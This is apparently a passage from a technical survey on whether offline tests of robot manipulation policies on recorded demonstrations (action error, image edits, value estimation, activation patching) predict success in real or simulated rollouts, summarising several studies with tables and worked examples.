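Those stored observations also differ between a recording and a rollout. On a recorded demonstration, the policy remembers the smooth and successful movements of an expert, whereas in a rollout it remembers its own. Yang and colleagues found signs that this matters when they trained policies with different lengths of history on RoboCasa's kitchen tasks. These are the averages over two training runs per length:

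| Observations available | Error on held-out demonstrations | Success in rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 47.2% |
| 2 | 0.148 | 47.7% |
| 5 | 0.138 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 0.132 | 48.3% |

Lengthening the policy's history from five observations to ten improved its fit to the demonstrations but lowered its success rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a longer history helps a policy imitate the expert but also makes it more sensitive to differences between the expert's execution and its own. The drop is about two and a half percentage points over two runs, so the result is tentative.

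Hiding part of the history shows what a particular policy relies on, not what the task needs. Yang and colleagues trained a policy of this size with ten observations, and its success fell to 27.9% when they gave it only the current one. A policy they trained with only the current observation reached 47.2% on the same tasks, so the first policy had learned to depend on information it could largely have done without.

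Recorded episodes leave out some states, so tests on them can miss a policy's abilities as well as its faults. The block-sorting demonstrations contained at most five swaps. In nine exploratory trials, Yang and colleagues let the robot carry on after it had finished, and in one of them it made 31 swaps in the correct order over more than 14 minutes. By then the policy's memory no longer held the start of the episode and contained histories absent from training, so no test on the demonstrations could have examined its decisions at that stage.

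Longer recordings of the policy's own rollouts would supply more realistic memories, but the stored movements would still be those the policy made without the edit. Only a closed-loop test lets the history develop under the edit.

### Copying the previous action

A policy that reads its past actions can fit a demonstration well by repeating the most recent action, because a smoothly moving arm usually continues what it was just doing. Such a policy also looks robust on a recording, because its action barely changes when the tester blurs the wall, the jar or the whole image. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies found policies whose actions kept a similar trend when the images were completely masked. Those policies could have been copying past actions or following a memorised movement for each task.

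Copying also hides effects that do exist. Suppose each action is a mixture of the previous action and a fresh response to the image, $g(x_t)$:

$$a_t = c\,a_{t-1} + (1-c)\,g(x_t).$$

Suppose a policy computes each action as 0.9 times the previous action plus 0.1 times a fresh response to the image, and blurring the wall shifts the fresh response by 10 millimetres. On a recording, the previous action is always the recorded one, so the blur changes the action by only 1 millimetre on every frame. In a rollout, the previous action already includes the effect of earlier blurred frames. Even if the images stayed the same, the shift would grow to 6.5 millimetres after ten decisions and approach 10 millimetres, ten times what the offline test measures.

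Existing recordings are enough to detect this habit, because the tester can replace the past action and keep the images the same. The tester can also feed the policy its own last output instead of the recorded action at every step, so that the shift builds up as it would in a rollout. But the images still show the arm on its recorded path, so they match the action history less with every step. Only a rollout can measure how far the arm drifts.

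### Conditions that never vary

In many robot datasets, each scene appears with only one task, so a policy that infers the task from the scene can output the same actions on every unedited frame as one that reads the instruction. More recordings of the same kind don't help distinguish the two policies.

The choice of tasks can also hide how much a factor matters. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the objects named in an instruction with random nouns, π0.5's success fell only from 98.2% to 96.6% on LIBERO-Object. On LIBERO-Goal, where the goal varies, it fell from 98.0% to 81.5%, and an unrelated sentence reduced it to 11.7%. A tester with recordings of only LIBERO-Object could underestimate how much the wording matters on LIBERO-Goal.

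More varied recordings solve this problem almost completely. The tester can record requests for different objects in the same scene, or record the same task with different walls and camera positions. The tester can also vary factors that are easy to edit, such as the instruction, without making new recordings. Rollouts need the same variety, because the problem remains if the robot always receives the same request in the same scene.

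### Changes that affect what happens next

Some changes in the world do not appear in the frame that the tester would edit. A full jar may look exactly like an empty one until the robot lifts it. The arm then sags, the jar tilts, and later images and joint readings differ. Before the lift, the tester has nothing to edit in the policy's input. New recordings with full jars would supply frames in which the arm sags, and the tester could examine how the policy responds to them. Only a rollout can show whether the response saves the jar, because that depends on what happens after the policy responds.

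People pose a similar problem, because they react to what a robot does. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) studies household robots that decide how to help. Earlier work tested such robots on records of people's routines, or on models of people that do not adapt. Suppose the record shows someone fetching a cup. If the robot has already brought the cup, the recorded person still fetches it, while a real person would go on to something else. If the robot has brought the wrong cup, a real person would have to put it back, and the record leaves out that work.

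Patel and Chernova compare a person's results and effort when working with the robot to what they would have been had the same person worked alone. They tested earlier methods with a language model playing a person who adapts to the robot. The methods performed far worse than the offline tests had suggested, and some made more work than they saved. The language model may not react as a real person would, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Longer or more varied recordings would not resolve that uncertainty, because no recording contains a person's reaction to something the robot did not do.

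## How offline findings have fared in rollouts

Several research groups have compared offline results with what robots did afterwards. Most scored policies on unaltered recordings, usually by action error. Action error differs from action change, but these comparisons show how a score from recordings can mislead. A few groups tested offline interventions more directly by editing the policy's input or internal activity and then running rollouts.

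### Action error on unaltered recordings

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. They were ACT, which predicts one best action chunk; Diffusion Policy, which refines random noise into an action chunk; SmolVLA; and π0.5, for which Cowling trained only the action expert. Each policy learned from 12 to 200 demonstrations. Cowling measured the action error of 82 checkpoints (trained versions of the policies) on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared it with the results of 930 rollouts on a real arm.

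Within each kind of policy, checkpoints with lower error tended to succeed more often. But extra demonstrations improve both error and success rate, so Cowling also simulated the correlation expected if success depended only on the number of demonstrations. A correlation of −1 in the table would mean that the checkpoint with lower error always succeeded more often. The two Diffusion Policy rows differ in whether the training data included the idle moments before the demonstrator first moved.

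| Policy | Rank correlation of error and success | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with equally many demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start kept | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Cowling therefore learned little from action error beyond how much data a checkpoint had seen. None of the values in the last column differs reliably from zero, but most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, too few to detect small differences.

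With 200 demonstrations, the types of policy with lower error tended to succeed less often (error and success had a correlation of +0.90). Diffusion Policy with the idle start kept had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. This is partly because errors grow as a policy predicts further ahead, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over 24. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both had 50 steps. Their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

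Nearly all of that gap came from rollouts in which the arm never moved. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts and 96% of rollouts for Diffusion Policy with the idle start kept, but never with ACT or π0.5. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved eventually, and their idle opening frames even favour a policy that stays still. When the arm did move, SmolVLA and π0.5 succeeded about equally often (71% and 73%), and SmolVLA's action error predicted success well (correlation −0.81).

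Cowling also found that a policy's training loss and action error can move in opposite directions. Diffusion and flow-matching policies train by repairing deliberately corrupted demonstrations, and the loss measures the error in those repairs. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error in the policies' actions fell by up to 29%. This is a reason for caution about Wulff and Cangelosi's instruction test, which measured changes in loss rather than in actions.

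These results all come from one task on one arm, in dimmer light than in the demonstrations. A much larger set of simulated rollouts shows a milder version of the same problem. Yang and colleagues trained 50 policies on 23 RoboCasa kitchen tasks, with five model sizes, five amounts of data and two training runs per combination. More data reduced action error and raised success at every model size, but increasing model size did not have the same effect. The table compares models of 44 million and 219 million parameters, averaged over the two runs.

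| Demonstrations per task | Reduction in action error from the larger model | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 6 points |
| 100 | 6% | 6 points |
| 300 | 13% | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 22% | 9 points |
| 2,900 | 23% | 6 points |

The larger model's advantage in action error was more than four times as large with 2,900 demonstrations as with 50, but its advantage in success was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that the data may lack variety, since RoboCasa generates its demonstrations by transforming a fixed set of human ones. If so, a larger model can copy the demonstrated movements more closely without getting better at the task.

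### Better choices of what to measure

*Critical Interval MSE* measures error only on the frames where accuracy decides the outcome, such as when the robot makes contact or aligns an object. An average over the whole demonstration would give each frame of reaching for a jar as much weight as each frame of grasping it. A vision-language model finds the critical frames in the video. The method also applies the smoothing that the robot would use in a rollout and tolerates small differences in timing.

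Suppose a recording has 100 frames, 80 of the journey and 20 of the grasp. Policy A has an error of 4 on the journey frames and 1 on the grasp frames, while policy B has errors of 2 and 3. The method takes the median over frames, so B has the lower error over the full recording (2 against 4), even though A has the lower error at the grasp (1 against 3).

Across 27 checkpoints on a simulated benchmark of 49 tasks, error on the critical frames had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary action error. When the checkpoints differed only in the amount of training data, ordinary error ranked them almost backwards (+0.90), while the correlation for critical-frame error was −0.70. Among three architectures, the one with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 25.8 percentage points below the best, and choosing by critical-frame error would have picked the best.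 On tasks absent from training, the correlation was −0.69 for critical-frame error and −0.36 for ordinary error. The researchers report consistent results on four real-robot tasks and do not claim that the measure can replace rollouts. The measure would also miss Cowling's most common failure, in which the arm never starts, because that failure occurs long before the first critical frame.

In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) searched much more widely for offline measures that correlate with success. They tested 281 policies in about 1,700 real trials in which a five-fingered hand grasped a network cable's connector and plugged it into a socket. They computed 67 offline measures for each checkpoint they tried. They counted a correlation as reliable only if it survived a correction for testing many measures at once and kept its sign whichever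 single policy they left out.

Five measures passed, but only among 21 insertion checkpoints of a single policy family, where their correlations with success ranged from −0.70 to −0.80. All five describe how smooth and direct the predicted path is, and they agree so closely that they amount to one measure. Validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 with success in the same group. No measure worked for groups that mixed colour-image policies with 3D point-cloud policies, and none predicted whether the hand would pick up the connector. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail at first contact, which a recording does not reproduce.

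One of the 67 measures, how sensitive the predicted actions are to small disturbances of the robot's state, resembles action change, but it was not among the five. That is mild evidence against using general sensitivity to predict success. However, slightly disturbing the joint readings does not test whether a policy relies on a particular thing, such as the wall.

### Estimating success from recordings

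Action error compares single decisions with a demonstrator's. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how often a policy would succeed, using recordings of other policies or people. In *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a network learns a value Q(x, a), the expected result of taking action a on input x and leaving every later action to the policy under test. Its training target for a recorded step is

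$$Q(x_t, a_t) \approx \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_{t+1})}\left[Q(x_{t+1}, a')\right],$$

where π is the policy and γ is a discount of at most 1 that reduces the value of late successes. At the last step of a recording, the target is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose γ is 1 and some recordings show a straight grip on the lid, which succeeds 90% of the time, while others show a tilted grip, which succeeds 20% of the time. A policy that behaves like the recordings until it reaches the lid and then chooses the tilted grip gets a value of 0.2 at the start. No recording shows that policy, but the network has learned from other attempts how often the tilted grip succeeds. If no recording contained a tilted grip, the network would have to extrapolate.

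On four groups of LIBERO tasks, the estimates differed from the policy's true discounted result by 2.3% to 5.6%. On the longest tasks, three simulators based on video models were off by 54% to 69%. Deng and colleagues then used 150 demonstrations and 100 rollouts of a separate policy to estimate the success of three policies that stacked blocks with a real arm. The average error was 7.5 ± 5.0%, compared with 10.3 ± 10.2% for the best video model, so the real-robot test does not clearly separate the two. The ranking results are also limited because they compare only four checkpoints in each LIBERO group and three policies on the real arm.

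Even this method can be unreliable when the policy never starts moving the arm. If the arm stays still and the next image is the same, the equation becomes Q = γQ. The only solution when γ = 0.99 is zero, which is correct. But Deng and colleagues used γ = 1 on the real robot. Any value of Q then satisfies the equation, so the estimate depends on how the network generalises from other frames.

Recordings that stop too early cause a related error. If a recording ends while the robot is recovering from a bad grasp, the recording's length affects the estimate of the policy's value. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) evaluate whether the policy will complete the task, and replace the usual equation with one that gives deliberately cautious values. They report that early cut-offs caused less error with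 their method than with two standard methods, in tests of a VLA and a diffusion policy on two simulated tasks.

Value estimates could also be combined with interventions. The same equation applies to a policy that sees every image with the wall blurred. The tester could blur the images given to the policy, leave those given to the value network unchanged, and estimate success with and without the blur. Unlike a change in the policy's action, the difference between the two estimates would include the blur's later consequences, provided that the recordings cover the states and actions the blur leads to. The main experiments in *RoboFQE* compare policies rather than image edits, so the method's accuracy there does not show that this would work.

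### What follows for action change

Except for the disturbance measure in Abbas and colleagues' list, these results provide little evidence about whether an action depends on a particular input. A policy with low action error can fail because its arm never starts moving, and an offline test can still correctly identify that its action depends on the wall. Poor correlations between action error and success are therefore not a reason to reject action change as a way to find out what a policy relies on.

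Cowling's correlations are a reason to be cautious about using action change to predict success. The number of demonstrations explains them, and task difficulty could similarly explain the correlation of −0.77 that Zhang and colleagues found between the NMR and success.

The choice of frames matters for action change too. Suppose blurring the wall moves one policy's gripper by 8 millimetres on the ten frames of the grasp and not at all on the other 90, for an average action change of 0.8 millimetres. Another policy's gripper moves by 1 millimetre on every frame, which is too little to affect a grasp. The first policy is more likely to drop the lid, even though its average is lower. Reporting the grasp frames separately would show this.

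Interventions could also reveal part of what the held-out demonstrations missed. Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening frames, with the arm still at rest, and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Light seems to matter. With the idle start kept, Diffusion Policy began to move in 16 of 50 rollouts in brighter light, while the same checkpoints did so in 2 of 50 in the usual dim light. A tester could darken the opening frames and see whether the predicted movement disappears. It is still unknown whether this test would predict which arms start moving.

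### From patched activity to a working policy

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* used an offline finding about a policy's internal activity to build new policies, then ran them. The finding came from patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another. The inputs were real camera photographs of 13 pairs of household objects, with each pair in two layouts, so they did not depend on a simulator's physics or rendering. All the photographs came from the first moment of an episode, before the arm had moved.

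To measure how far a patch redirected the arm, the researchers converted the predicted commands into a path, using the arm's geometry. Let $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ be the change in this path that the patch causes, and $\Delta_{\text{word}}$ the change that results when the instruction names the other object and the scene stays the same. The measure is

$$E = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patch}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{word}}}{\Delta_{\text{word}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{word}}},$$

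where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. A value of 0 means no movement towards the other object's path, and 1 means that the patch moved the path all the way there.

Take only the end of the path, and suppose the instruction asks for an apple and a banana lies 20 centimetres to its right. If the patched path ends 12 centimetres to the right of the apple and 5 centimetres higher, then

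$$E = \frac{12 \times 20 + 5 \times 0}{20^2} = 0.6.$$

The 5 centimetres of height do not count, because they are neither towards the banana nor away from it. Unlike a squared action change, E therefore separates a change of target from a general disturbance. But a patch could move the arm far upwards and still score zero. To check for this, the researchers also measured total displacement, and the same layers stood out.

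In each of the three policies tested, a few neighbouring connections between the vision-language model and the action expert had most of the influence. The largest effects were:

| Policy | One connection patched | Three neighbouring connections patched |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | over 0.50 | nearly 0.70 |
| π0.5 | over 0.35 | over 0.70 |
| MolmoAct2 | nearly 0.30 | over 0.40 |

Other connections still mattered somewhat. When the researchers patched everything except the strongest one or three, the path still moved appreciably.

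If the action expert gets most of what it needs through a few connections, a policy with only those connections should still work. The researchers built versions of MolmoBot with only a few of its usual 36 connections and ran each on the same 3,000 simulated episodes, 1,000 per task. Some went through the full training procedure with the reduced design. Others started from the released policy and had 50,000 training steps to adapt to having fewer connections. The percentages below count an episode as a success if the robot reached the goal at any point.

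| Connections kept | Training | Pick up | Pick and place | Place next to an object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released policy | 62.0% | 57.4% | 21.2% | 46.9% |
| 23–25 | Full | 57.7% | 59.2% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| 24 | Full | 63.0% | 53.0% | 20.8% | 45.6% |
| 23–25 | Adapted | 56.8% | 55.4% | 23.1% | 45.1% |
| 24 | Adapted | 54.7% | 54.0% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| 12 | Adapted | 25.7% | 20.9% | 6.9% | 17.8% |

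Keeping three connections left the average almost unchanged, at 46.7% compared with 46.9%, and reduced the computation for each action chunk by a third. Each average has a margin of error of ±1.7 points, which covers chance differences between episodes but not between training runs.

The last row controls for the possibility that MolmoBot has more connections than it needs and any one of them would do. Keeping connection 12 instead of 24, with the same amount of adaptation, reduced success from 44.5% to 17.8%, so the choice of connection matters.

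Even with this control, connection 24 might do better than connection 12 because it comes later and not because the offline test picked it out. Connection 12 draws on an early layer of the vision-language model, so a policy that keeps only that connection also loses everything the later layers compute. Keeping only a connection from well after the band, such as number 30, would help tell these explanations apart.

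The offline test covered only the first moment of each episode, yet the reduced policies went on to grasp and place objects. The researchers argue that success would have fallen if the later stages depended on very different connections. But retraining weakens this argument, as it did for the image classifiers that Hooker and colleagues retrained on edited images. A policy trained with only three connections can learn to send all its information through them, whatever the original policy did. The rollouts are good evidence that the offline finding is a useful guide for design. To test the original policy itself, one could keep its weights fixed and replace the activity in the other 33 connections with an average during each rollout.

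The researchers also trained a version of π0.5 whose action expert read only layers 14 to 16 of 18, and ran it on a real robot. It succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, against 64 of 100 for the version with all 18 layers. With so few trials, the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 16. The reduced version also finished its successful trials faster, averaging 26.5 seconds instead of 34.9 over the seven tasks. The offline test results gave no reason to expect this speedup. The researchers think the reduced version may overfit less, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

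None of these rollouts tested whether patching the activity throughout an attempt would make the robot pick up the other object, which is the most literal reading of E. Jiang and colleagues found that naming another object changed their policies' predicted actions but seldom changed which object the arm went for in rollouts. This is a reason not to assume that patching would make the robot pick up the other object.

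### Predicting failures from edited photographs

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used edited photographs to predict how often a real robot would succeed under twelve conditions it had not yet encountered: red, green and blue light, three new table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing close by, and a different table height. They studied two diffusion policies that grasp objects from a table, both of which succeeded in about 65% of trials under normal conditions.

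For each condition, an image-editing model altered the first frames of held-out episodes, following instructions such as adding a large black bin beside the mat. It made four versions of each frame, and a vision-language model chose the best one or rejected all four. This gave 100 edited observations per condition.

Majumdar and colleagues scored each edited observation by how far the policy's internal representation of it lay from the most similar ones in the training data, not by how much the policy's action changed. They set a threshold so that the share of normal images beyond it equalled the normal failure rate, about 35%. They then used the share of edited images within the threshold as the predicted success rate under a new condition. If 90 of 100 images with a raised table lay beyond the threshold, the predicted success rate would be 10%.

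More than 500 trials on the robot gave these results, where the average error is the gap between predicted and measured success rates:

| Policy | Rank correlation over the twelve conditions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of diffusion and motion planning | 0.8 | 10 points |
| Plain diffusion | 0.7 | 19 points |

For the hybrid policy, the method correctly predicted that changing the table height would greatly reduce performance and that a person nearby would have little effect. In the trials, the new height reduced the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, and the person's presence left it roughly unchanged.

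Majumdar and colleagues describe both errors as roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials per condition. That explanation fits the plain diffusion policy less well than the other policy. With 20 trials, a perfect prediction would miss the measured rate by only about 9 points on average, and the plain policy's error is twice that. They also used different settings for the two policies, and the plain policy's predictions depended on those settings. Predicting the results of a new policy with settings fixed beforehand would be a harder test.

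Some of the error could come from the edits. The editing model changed the colour of the light without changing the shadows, and it edited the overhead and wrist views separately, so an added object did not have a consistent shape across them. But using real first frames from the new conditions did not help much. The average errors were then 20 and 21 points, though with only about 20 images per condition instead of 100. Much of the error probably comes from predicting how a whole attempt will go from how unfamiliar its first frame looks. The method also cannot predict the effect of changes that are not visible in the image, such as an object's extra weight.

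The predictions were still accurate enough to be useful. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst, then retrained it. Success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold under the other light and table colours, where they had collected no new demonstrations.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether edited recordings predict real failures, and its results are encouraging. It does not validate action change as a predictor, because an image can be unfamiliar to a policy without changing the policy's actions. Computing the action change for each edit, using the same photographs and trials, could show whether action change or unfamiliarity predicts failures better.

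### Between a recording and a rollout

Pseudo-simulation, a method from self-driving car research, scores a policy's responses at recorded states and at nearby states generated in advance. For the jar task, a tester might generate images with the gripper one, two and three centimetres to either side of its recorded position, then run the policy on each image with the wall sharp and with the wall blurred.

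This would show whether the policy steers back towards the lid from positions outside the recording. If it corrects half of a two-centimetre error with the sharp wall and hardly any of it with the blurred one, the blur is more dangerous than the recorded frames suggest. The tester still does not have to simulate the policy's movements step by step. But the generated images may be flawed, and the test does not carry the results of the policy's actions beyond one decision. It still cannot cover cases where the lid slips from the gripper.

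### Testing an offline finding in rollouts

These cases suggest that a tester can follow up an offline result by first writing down what the result predicts for rollouts, then running matched rollouts with the edit and with a control edit.

In the earlier example, repainting a blue wall red moved the gripper by 12 millimetres, and repainting it the same blue moved it by 1. If this happened during the grasp, where the lid tolerates an error of 5 millimetres, the tester would predict that the red wall will lower success more than the repainted blue one, and that the extra failures will happen at the lid, with the gripper off to the side that the recordings indicated. Writing this prediction down before the rollout matters because the tester could afterwards find some support for almost any offline result in success, speed or the manner of failure, as the shorter task times of the reduced π0.5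 illustrate.

The tester then runs three rollouts from each starting scene: one with the original images, one with the red wall and one with the repainted blue wall. The software edits every camera image before it reaches the policy. In a simulator, all three rollouts can start from the same state and use the same generation noise. On a real robot, the tester can only match the scenes closely and vary the order of the rollouts.

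Suppose the tester uses 120 scenes. In 33 of them the robot succeeds with the repainted blue wall and fails with the red one, and in 9 the reverse happens. Compared with the blue wall, the red wall lowers the success rate by (33 − 9)/120, or 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about ±10. At the manual pace that Sandhu and colleagues measured, the 360 rollouts would take about 24 hours on a real robot. If both edits had lowered success equally, the editing itself would be the more likely cause. If neither had lowered it, the policy might have corrected the shift before it affected the outcome.

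A prediction that nothing will change also needs to state the largest change it allows. The claim that MolmoBot works as well with three connections could be stated as a loss of no more than 3 points, and 3,000 episodes per version are enough to test that. A hundred real trials of each version of π0.5 are too few, because a 10-point loss could easily go undetected.
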